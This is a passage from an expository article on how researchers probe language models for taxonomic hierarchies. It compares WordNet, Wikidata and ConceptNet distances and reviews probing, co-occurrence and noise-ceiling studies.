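| WordNet 3.0, fish sense | percoid fish | 8 | 5 |
| ConceptNet 5.8 | nine, including toothed whale, fish and software | 2 | 1 |
| Tree used by Sakata and colleagues | Cetacea | 2 | 4 |

In ConceptNet, "dolphin" is fewer links from "fish" than from "mammal". In NCBI Taxonomy's *Delphinidae* entry, the family of marine dolphins is 9 links below Mammalia. The distance from dolphins to mammals can range from 2 to 9 links across these sources, even when they all list dolphins as mammals.

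Wikidata records most biological ranks with a separate property, "parent taxon", so "dolphin" is a poor test of its "subclass of" links, and "airport" is a better one. WordNet 3.0 puts "airport" and "aerodrome" in the same synset, 0 links apart, while Wikidata lists one as a subclass of the other. In WordNet, "station" is 3 links from "airport", by way of "facility", but in Wikidata it is a direct parent of "airport". A model can't match both hierarchies, and neither is clearly wrong.

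### Mapping children to parents

The most detailed probing study beyond WordNet is *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026). They tested two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. They looked at the middle layers and included multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", whereas Kiho Park and colleagues had studied only the last layer and single-token words.

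Their method follows the model's own computation. When a prompt asks what Osaka is part of, an early layer holds a vector s for "Osaka" and a later layer a vector o for "Japan". The researchers approximate the computation between them by a linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight training examples. Each level of each domain has its own map, so the step from city to country has a different W from the step from country to region.

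They then run the map backwards. With W† as an approximate inverse of W,

v = W†(o − b)

gives a direction for each parent, which they average over examples and scale to length 1. For a new child with the vector a, the probe picks the parent whose direction v has the largest dot product with a. This also works for parents that weren't in the training data. In the location domain, the team trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

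They also tested whether the model uses these directions. To move a child from one parent to another, they changed its vector h at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

where β sets the strength of the change. An intervention succeeded if the model then considered the new parent more likely than the old one. For example, they got Llama to call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but failed to turn LeBron James from a basketball player into a tennis player.

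The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The "items kept" are the lowest-level items whose parent the model had already picked correctly in a multiple-choice question.

| Domain | Items kept | Possible parents at that level | Accuracy | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 196 of 235 | 18 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Persons | 202 of 224 | 33 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisms | 389 of 461 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
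| Locations | 25,037 of 27,971 | 168 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 1,959 of 4,464 | 140 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

A standard linear classifier did worse in every domain, scoring 0.55 for organisms, even though its training data had to include some of the test items. Larger models did no better. On the items that all four models knew, the smallest Llama scored 0.90 for organisms and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.75. Orhan and colleagues had found the opposite trend with size for path length in WordNet, at least up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

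The success of the interventions depended a lot on the prompt. The largest Qwen3 model had a success rate of only 0.12 for organisms, and Sakata and colleagues suggest that it may not encode the relevant information linearly. But when they replaced the multiple-choice prompt with plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", the rate rose to 0.47 for organisms and from 0.28 to 0.78 for persons. The prompt format is therefore a more likely cause of the low success rates than a lack of linear encoding.

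The hierarchical information took up about 150 to 250 dimensions out of 3,072 to 5,120. A map trained in one domain often identified parents in another fairly well, but interventions across domains mostly failed. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace, a limited set of directions within the model's full space.

They also argue that directions are arranged similarly within each domain's subspace. They treated the directions as points and compared how groups and loops form in each domain as one joins points at increasing distances. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from film reviews and other texts. However, the parents' directions all have length 1, while the vectors for the ordinary nouns came directly from the model. Unless the researchers rescaled those vectors, which they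 don't mention, some of the gap may come from differences in length.

### Does this confirm the WordNet results?

The study shows that models encode parent–child relations outside WordNet's noun hierarchy, but it doesn't test Wikidata's taxonomy. Sakata and colleagues used GPT-5 to propose the entries for persons and organizations, and used Wikidata only to confirm that they exist. They avoided Wikidata's categories because some have rarely used names. The organisms came from Park and colleagues' data, rearranged by biological rank.

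Accuracy falls from organizations to persons to organisms as the number of possible parents rises, and the two domains with more than a hundred possible parents score lowest. The averages therefore can't show that Llama organizes companies better than animals, though the researchers correct for guessing in a separate breakdown by level.

The domains also contain different kinds of link. Osaka, for example, is linked to Japan as a part rather than as a kind. The research topics are doubtful for another reason. The target places computer science under "Physical Sciences", and the probe lost a point for choosing "Social Sciences", but neither label describes computer science well, and a library catalogue could reasonably use a third.

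In every domain, each item has only one parent. This avoids the problem of "dog", which has more than one parent in WordNet. It also excludes people who had two careers, such as actors who became politicians.

The multiple-choice filter matters most for research topics, where it removed more than half of the items at the lowest level. The filter makes sense for studying how a model stores what it knows, but it also removes most cases where the model and the hierarchy disagree, which are the ones that could reveal a fault in the hierarchy. The 0.52 for research topics describes only topics that Llama had already classified the same way as the target hierarchy.

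In one of the published errors, the probe correctly placed "dolphin" under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but predicted "Fish" at the next level, where the target is "Mammal". Open English Wordnet still lists "dolphin" as a name for the mahimahi, but that sense can't explain both answers because no mahimahi belongs to Cetacea. If the filter also covered this step, Llama had already answered "Mammal" when asked directly, so the error would lie in what the probe read from the middle layers. Perhaps whales and fish are close together there because texts mention both in connection with the sea.

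The example also shows that the probe evaluates each level separately. For the Chinese city of Leping, it chose "India" and then "Eastern Asia", although India is not in Eastern Asia. The accuracies are averages over single steps, so complete chains must be right less often. If each of the two steps for organisms were independently right 72% of the time, both would be right only 52% of the time.

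The method doesn't require steps to have equal length, because each level has its own map. Like Park and colleagues' right angles, the results therefore support grouping children under parents but not counting links.

### Asking models about ten taxonomies

Before Sakata and colleagues, researchers had compared taxonomies by asking models questions. In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) built a test called TaxoGlimpse from ten taxonomies and gave it to 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The ten taxonomies don't include WordNet, Wikidata or ConceptNet. They range in size from eBay's product categories, with 595 entries in 3 levels, to NCBI's classification of organisms, with almost 2.2 million entries in 7 levels.

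A typical question was whether Sinitic is a type of Sino-Tibetan language, and a model could answer yes, no or "I don't know". Questions with a wrong parent were either easy, using a random entry from the right level, or hard, using a sibling of the true parent. In a hierarchy of pets, "Is a corgi a type of cat?" would be a hard question.

The models did well on shopping categories and much worse on specialised taxonomies such as biology. In most taxonomies they also did worse towards the bottom. In a chain of Chinese languages, GPT-4 correctly accepted the links near the root but rejected those from Hailu to Hakka and from Hakka to "Middle-Modern-Sinitic". Larger models weren't reliably better, and worked examples in the prompt made little difference to the best ones.

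These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The trend with depth matches what Aspillaga and colleagues found for WordNet. But when Peng and colleagues tested WiKC, Mixtral was more accurate about deep classes than about shallow ones. They suggest that it's easier to decide whether someone is a poet than whether he is a "corporate body". Whether general or specific classes are harder seems to depend on what the editors put at the top of the hierarchy, which is everyday words in shopping categories and abstractions in Wikidata.

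TaxoGlimpse can't separate the effect of a taxonomy's structure from the effect of its vocabulary. The product taxonomies contain words that are common on the web, while the biological taxonomies contain millions of rare species names. A model that knew every common word and no rare ones would produce much the same ranking of the taxonomies, even if all ten were equally well made.

### Comparing hierarchies on the same words

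No published study appears to train one probe on distances from WordNet, Wikidata and ConceptNet for the same words, and no probe seems to use ConceptNet's is-a links to measure distance. It is therefore unknown whether the correlations with WordNet's path lengths would hold with Wikidata or ConceptNet.

A simpler test than predicting exact distances might transfer more easily to other hierarchies. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*, Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023) took parts of WordNet with 10 to 50 terms and tested only which of two concepts is closer to a third. For instance, a concept should be closer to its parent than to its grandparent. Random distances were right in 50.2% of comparisons, fastText's fixed word vectors in 60.3% and the best language model in 70.3%. BERT did worse than fastText. The models also saw each concept's WordNet definition,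 which often names the parent, so even these modest scores may be slightly too high.

This kind of test needs only the order of nearby concepts, so extra levels near the root wouldn't affect it, but redundant links would. In Wikidata, "station" is both a parent and a grandparent of "airport", so the rule that parents are closer than grandparents can't be applied to this pair until someone removes the direct link.

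Finding the same words in all three resources would be fairly easy, because many ConceptNet pages link to the matching entries in WordNet and Wikidata, but someone would still have to choose the senses. The ConceptNet page for "dolphin" links to two Wikidata items, one for the animal and one apparently for the file manager. ConceptNet also refers to WordNet 3.1, while many other resources refer to 3.0, so *CSKG* (2020), which merged seven such resources, needed 117,097 mappings to connect the two versions.

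## What can a good or a poor fit to WordNet show?

If a probe recovers WordNet's distances well, the model's vectors contain information that correlates with those distances. That doesn't show that the model has built a taxonomy, because word vectors made only from counts of which words appear near each other would also fit WordNet to some extent. A poor fit is even harder to interpret, because a faulty target, an unsuitable probe and a missing hierarchy can each produce a low score.

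### Words that are close in WordNet appear together in text

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, counted how often nouns appear near each other in English Wikipedia. They gave each pair of words i and j the score

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is the value it would have if the words occurred independently. A score of 0 means the words appear near each other as often as they would by chance, and the maximum score is 2.

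The researchers sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 links and averaged their scores. The average fell roughly exponentially with distance, and they fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links. Each extra link multiplies the score by about 0.29. The table gives the curve's values, with two further columns calculated from them.

| Links | f(d) | Meetings compared with chance | Squared distance between vectors |
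|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.80 times | 2.79 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.18 times | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 times | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 times | 3.91 |

The last column applies to word2vec, which gives words vectors whose dot products approximate M. The squared distance between two words d links apart is then 2f(0) − 2f(d). This rises with every link, so distances between vectors built only from average co-occurrence rates would have a perfect Spearman correlation with path length in WordNet.

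Real pairs scatter around the averages. For example, "penguin" and "Antarctica" probably appear together often but are far apart in WordNet. All the links beyond the fourth together add less than 0.03 to the squared distance, so even slight scatter would scramble the order of distant pairs. On this account, raw vectors should rank close words fairly well and distant words badly. Orhan and colleagues' low correlations for nouns from the whole hierarchy are consistent with this but could have other explanations. A trained probe, unlike raw vectors, can rescale the space.

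### Splitting the tree from coarse to fine

The same curve also predicts how the vectors spread out along their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along them. Nava and Wyart illustrate the prediction with seven words: "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under "plant" and "bird" and "fish" under "animal".

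With the fitted curve, the total squared length of the seven vectors is 7 × 1.967, or about 13.8. The first component accounts for 3.5 of this and has the same sign for every word. The second accounts for 2.7 and separates the plant words from the animal words. The next two account for 1.8 each and separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish".

The value for "flower" and "tree" is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80. The broader split has a larger value because it also reflects how close "plant" is to "flower" and "tree", and how close "animal" is to "bird" and "fish". Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits have larger values than finer ones of the same kind in any balanced binary tree where the score is positive and falls with distance. This result concerns the size of the values, not the order in which a model learns the splits, so it doesn't conflict with Orhan and colleagues, who did not find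 that broad categories appear first during training.

To test the prediction, the researchers sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared their leading components with the predicted ones. Word2vec-style vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, both matched the predictions much better than they did after the researchers randomly reshuffled the words. They also matched better than when the researchers reshuffled only the 15 words within each tree.

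The Gemma result is more informative than the result for the word2vec-style vectors. The researchers calculated those vectors directly from the co-occurrence scores, so a match mainly confirms that the scores fall with distance, whereas Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text. However, the match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, and Orhan and colleagues found WordNet's path lengths easiest to recover in middle layers. The co-occurrence account is therefore best supported in a part of the model that path-length probes seldom use.

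Nava and Wyart also reproduced the near-perpendicular steps from parent to child that Kiho Park and colleagues had reported. They built artificial vectors from the fitted curve, estimated concept vectors from them in the same way, and found that the steps were nearly perpendicular, as in Gemma. The result shows that perpendicular steps can follow from a score that falls with distance, without any special mechanism for hierarchy. It doesn't show that raw text is enough to produce them, because the artificial vectors have WordNet's distances built in.

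The pattern also depends on using concept vectors, which combine the vectors of all of a concept's descendants. For single words one link apart, the fitted curve implies an angle of about 127° between the parent's vector and the step to the child.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not serve a function in the model. Their explanation concerns where the geometry comes from, so a model might still use a hierarchy it learned from co-occurrence, just as a child might learn that dogs are animals from hearing the two words together. To find out whether a model uses the geometry, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the model's answers change, as Sakata and colleagues did with parents such as "basketball player".

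### What the co-occurrence test left out

This is good evidence that words close together in WordNet tend to appear together in text. It is weak evidence that a link means the same thing throughout WordNet, because the researchers removed most of the unevenness during preparation.

They kept only single words that are also single tokens in Gemma, and paired each synset with one word, preferring words used mostly in that sense. This left 11,735 noun synsets, about one in seven of those in WordNet. Where a synset had several parents, they kept the one that placed it deepest in the hierarchy, so "dog" stays under "canine" and loses its shorter path through "domestic animal".

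They then attached each remaining word to its nearest remaining ancestor, so any scientific levels that the filter removed no longer counted. From the result, they sampled trees in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. A synset with 400 hyponyms therefore contributes two at a time, just like a synset with only two. Only 21 synsets had enough suitable descendants to head a 15-word tree.

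The proofs also depend on this regularity. Nava and Wyart treat WordNet's irregular trees as disturbed versions of the ideal tree, and their exact results don't apply to them. The fall in co-occurrence depends less on the preparation, since it also appeared when they measured distances between the same filtered words in the original hierarchy.

One of their checks comes close to Resnik's question about uneven links. They grouped pairs by the depth of their lowest common ancestor and found that co-occurrence falls with distance in every group, which rules out depth alone as the cause. A test of whether links are equal would instead compare the scores of pairs at the same distance across groups and domains. If animal words two links apart co-occurred as often as furniture words two links apart, that would be fairly direct evidence that the links are comparable, at least as far as texts reflect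 them.

### New pairs and new words

A good fit can also come from what the probe learned about particular words. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020), Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues trained a probe to decide from BERT's vectors whether one word is a hypernym of another. The false pairs were difficult because the wrong hypernym came from the same broad group as the right one, such as an insect label for a bird.

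The words to be classified never appeared in the probe's training data. The hypernyms appeared there in one condition but not in the other. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Vectors | Hypernym already met | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Best fixed word vectors | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4% | 47.5% |

(Cao and colleagues' later summary swaps the words, describing the first condition as one in which only the hypernym was new.)

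A probe that has seen many examples of birds can learn what their vectors have in common and then recognise a new bird, without learning what "is a kind of" means in general. On hypernyms new to the probe, BERT lost practically all of its advantage over fixed vectors.

The low score may also be due to a lack of variety in the probe's training data. The material covered only nine categories, including "bird", "tool" and "vegetable", so the probe had to learn a general relation from a handful of hypernyms. It could have failed to do so even if BERT's vectors did encode the relation.

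The researchers also asked BERT to complete sentences of the form "A robin is a ___". Choosing from the nine categories, it was right for 68% of 576 words. With plurals ("robins are ___") it was right for 44%, and it completed "cars are" with "trees". It got both versions right for only 37% of the words. Accuracy was 78% for pairs whose exact wording, "X is a Y", occurred in Wikipedia, which suggests that BERT had partly memorised phrases. BERT is an old model, so these figures don't show how well current models would do, but any model can answer this kind of probe from memorised phrases.

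The obvious remedy is to keep the training and test words entirely separate, as Cao and colleagues did in 2026, but this means discarding a lot of data. If researchers hold out a quarter of the words, only one random pair in sixteen has both words in the test set. Another three in eight have one word in each set and must be discarded. General words are a particular problem, because if "animal" is held out, no training pair can include it.

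Path length is the same in both directions, so even a perfect fit to it would not show which end of the tree is the top. Cao and colleagues tested direction separately by swapping the two words, which should change the probe's answer from hypernym to hyponym. After subtracting the score of a random-vector control, they found that Llama 3.1 got both orders right for only 18% of hypernym pairs, and the other models did worse. A depth probe can help because depth distinguishes the general end of the tree from the specific end.

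### Three causes of the same low score

Suppose that an ideal hierarchy existed, with the correct distance for every pair of concepts. A probe's score would then depend on how well WordNet matches the ideal distances, how well the model matches them, and how well the probe's output matches what the model contains. If the errors at these three points are unrelated, the correlations simply multiply:

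observed score = (WordNet and ideal) × (model and ideal) × (probe and model)

The figures below are invented.

| Main cause | WordNet and ideal | Model and ideal | Probe and model | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the target | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Missing hierarchy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Unsuitable probe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

We can't tell from the final 0.41 which of the three cases is true. Random-tree controls don't help either, because they guard against a probe that is too powerful, and here the probe may be too weak.

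A poor fit to WordNet may result from how the fit is measured. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to predict hypernyms. On tests of whether its vectors place related concepts in the right order, it scored 37.7%, below the 53.3% of ordinary RoBERTa and the 50% expected from guessing. The tests compared vectors by cosine similarity, but the model's training had rewarded correct answers from an added classification layer, without requiring the vectors themselves to be close together. A model can be good at naming hypernyms and still have vectors that fit the hierarchy badly.

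To separate the causes of a poor fit, researchers have to change one thing at a time. If correcting some of WordNet's links raises the scores of many different models, the poor fit probably came from WordNet. If a different probe does better on the same vectors and still fails on random trees, the first probe was unsuitable. It is hardest to show that a model lacks a hierarchy, because that requires low scores with several reasonable targets and probes. Even then, a probe nobody has tried might find one.

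### Asking only which of two concepts is closer

Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues used one fairer design, which tests only the order of distances, not their exact values. Their overall scores average six tests, each comparing two of a concept's relatives: its parent, its grandparent, a sibling, or a more distant relative under the same grandparent.

| Expected order | fastText | BERT | DistilRoBERTa | MPNet |
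|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent closer than grandparent | 79.7% | 75.8% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Parent closer than sibling | 49.9% | 37.9% | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| Parent closer than distant relative | 81.6% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Grandparent closer than sibling | 24.1% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| Grandparent closer than distant relative | 48.5% | 43.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Sibling closer than distant relative | 78.2% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 80.6% |

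The DistilRoBERTa and MPNet models had extra training in comparing the meanings of sentences, which may account for their lead.

These results are more informative than a single correlation because they show which relatives the model puts in the wrong order. BERT ranked the sibling above the parent in 62% of cases, which is too consistent to be noise. In its vectors, a corgi would tend to be closer to a dalmatian than to "dog". This is reasonable if concepts are arranged by likeness, since two breeds have more in common with each other than with a general term, but it conflicts with WordNet, where a parent is one link away and a sibling is two.

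The test of grandparents against siblings should not count towards a fit with WordNet, because both are two links away from the concept being tested. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues say they found no expected order in the literature. They put the grandparent first because, when building a taxonomy, a link to a correct but distant ancestor does less damage than a link to a wrong concept. Every model in the table preferred the sibling. Without this test, the best model's average rises from 70% to 78%, fastText's from 60% to 68% and BERT's from 54% to 61%.

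Ordinal tests ignore how much closer one concept is than another. These particular tests also cover only small neighbourhoods, so a model could pass them all and still misplace animals relative to furniture. That loss is modest because WordNet's distances across domains are doubtful, but the tests are still affected by wrong links and unevenly fine divisions lower in the hierarchy.

Representational similarity analysis can also compare ranks over a whole set of words, without training a probe. Researchers list the distances between all pairs of words in the model and in the target, then correlate the two lists. Because the method has no parameters to fit, it cannot learn the hierarchy from training data, but it will miss a hierarchy that lies in only a few of the model's dimensions.

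The number of pairs is a poor guide to how strong the evidence from such a correlation is, because each word appears in many pairs. Thirty words form 435 pairs, but these are far from 435 independent observations. A safer method is to shuffle the words in one list many times and count how often the shuffled lists give a correlation at least as strong. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare words for states of water with temperatures. For differences between concepts, such as the step from "icy water" to "boiling water", the correlation was 0.62. The shuffled versions averaged 0.31, because steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the words mean. For plain distances between words, the shuffled correlations should average close to zero, but they will vary more than the number of pairs suggests.

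### Separate domains and other parents

Researchers can also keep WordNet's distances but report scores separately for domains such as animals, tools and feelings. A probe then can't raise its score just by predicting that animal pairs tend to be further apart than furniture pairs. Extra levels above a domain also don't affect its score, as long as the shortest paths stay inside the domain.

Scores within domains will usually be lower because the distances cover a narrower range, so comparing a score for feelings with a score for animals requires allowing for their different ranges. Training one probe on all the domains and scoring it on each would show where a common unit of distance fails, while training a separate probe for each domain would show whether the hierarchy is present at all. Separate probes need more data because each learns from only a fraction of the words.

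Repeating the analysis with other choices of parent takes very little work. Researchers could score the same probe against shortest paths, against paths through the deepest parent, and with all doubtful pairs left out. If the model's overall score hardly changes, pairs such as "dog" and "animal" are too rare in the test set to matter. If it changes a lot, the published figure depends on a decision that many papers don't mention.

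A rule could score highest because it happens to agree with word frequency or co-occurrence, so the highest score doesn't show that a rule is correct. Trying several rules also gives researchers several chances of a good result, so they should name their main rule before they see any scores and report the others beside it.

### How high could a perfect model score?

A noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect model could be expected to get, given the errors in the target. Researchers can easily estimate it for human ratings by splitting the raters into two random halves, averaging each half's ratings for each item, and correlating the two sets of averages. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all raters is 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling for a model's correlation is the square root of that reliability. With r = 0.80, the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is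 0.94.

WordNet has only one set of links, so its reliability can't be estimated by comparing two halves of the data. Miller and Hristea's double labelling comes closest, but it covered only the distinction between classes and instances. Several trained people could independently place a sample of a few hundred words in a hierarchy, and the agreement between their distances would give a ceiling for that sample. This would be slow and expensive. People trained with the same guidelines would also repeat any bias in those guidelines, so the ceiling would reflect only random errors.

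The limits of the probe are easier to measure. Researchers can make artificial vectors that contain WordNet's tree exactly, using the construction with one perpendicular direction per link, and compress them to the same number of dimensions as the model's vectors. They then train and test the usual probe on these vectors with the same words. The probe's score is roughly what it would get on a model with a perfect copy of WordNet.

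This score could be well below 1 for a probe like Orhan and colleagues', which had far fewer dimensions than there were synsets. The probe also has little chance to learn how long the last link above a held-out leaf should be, because that link has its own direction in the exact construction and no training pair contains it. A real model's score of 0.42 would be close to the limit if the artificial vectors scored 0.50, but poor if they scored 0.95.

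The result also depends on the assumed geometry. Compression mixes the links' directions, and a real model might mix them in a way that makes the probe work better or worse. Testing several kinds of artificial vectors would therefore be more useful than testing one, because it would give a range of results.

### Scoring against several targets at once

WordNet agrees to some extent with human similarity ratings, and both may agree with word co-occurrence. A model's correlation with WordNet could therefore come entirely from what WordNet shares with human ratings or with co-occurrence. To check, researchers need to compare the same vectors with all three measures on the same words. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used representational similarity analysis to make this kind of comparison for grammar. They showed that BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject more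 than less relevant words, which is more informative than showing that it reflects the subject at all.

With two targets, a partial correlation estimates how far the model and WordNet still agree once the part that human ratings can predict has been removed from both. Let r(M,W) be the correlation between model and WordNet, r(M,H) that between model and human ratings, and r(W,H) that between WordNet and human ratings. The partial correlation is

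[r(M,W) − r(M,H) · r(W,H)] / √[(1 − r(M,H)²)(1 − r(W,H)²)]

In an invented example, the model's correlation is 0.5 with WordNet and 0.6 with human ratings, and the correlation between WordNet and human ratings is 0.5. With human ratings held constant, the model's correlation with WordNet falls from 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.29. With WordNet held constant, its correlation with human ratings falls from 0.6 to 0.47. This model would follow people more than WordNet, though some agreement with WordNet remains.

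It would be tempting to credit the remaining 0.29 to knowledge of WordNet's taxonomy. But human ratings contain errors, and a noisy measure removes too little. Dividing r(M,H) and r(W,H) by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for this:

| Reliability of the human ratings | Corrected partial correlation with WordNet |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 |

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.6, noise in them would account for all of the 0.29. A partial correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how reliable the ratings are. Large rating studies make their ratings more reliable by using many raters per pair, but they cover a few thousand pairs at most, and a probe for path length may train on far more.

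Co-occurrence should also be among the targets, since it is much easier to collect than ratings. Researchers can count it for any pair of words in a large body of text, or use the distances between word2vec vectors trained on that text. If a language model still agreed with WordNet after researchers held co-occurrence constant, counts of neighbouring words could not fully explain the agreement. If the agreement disappeared, the model might still have a usable hierarchy, but its fit to WordNet would not be evidence of anything beyond those counts.
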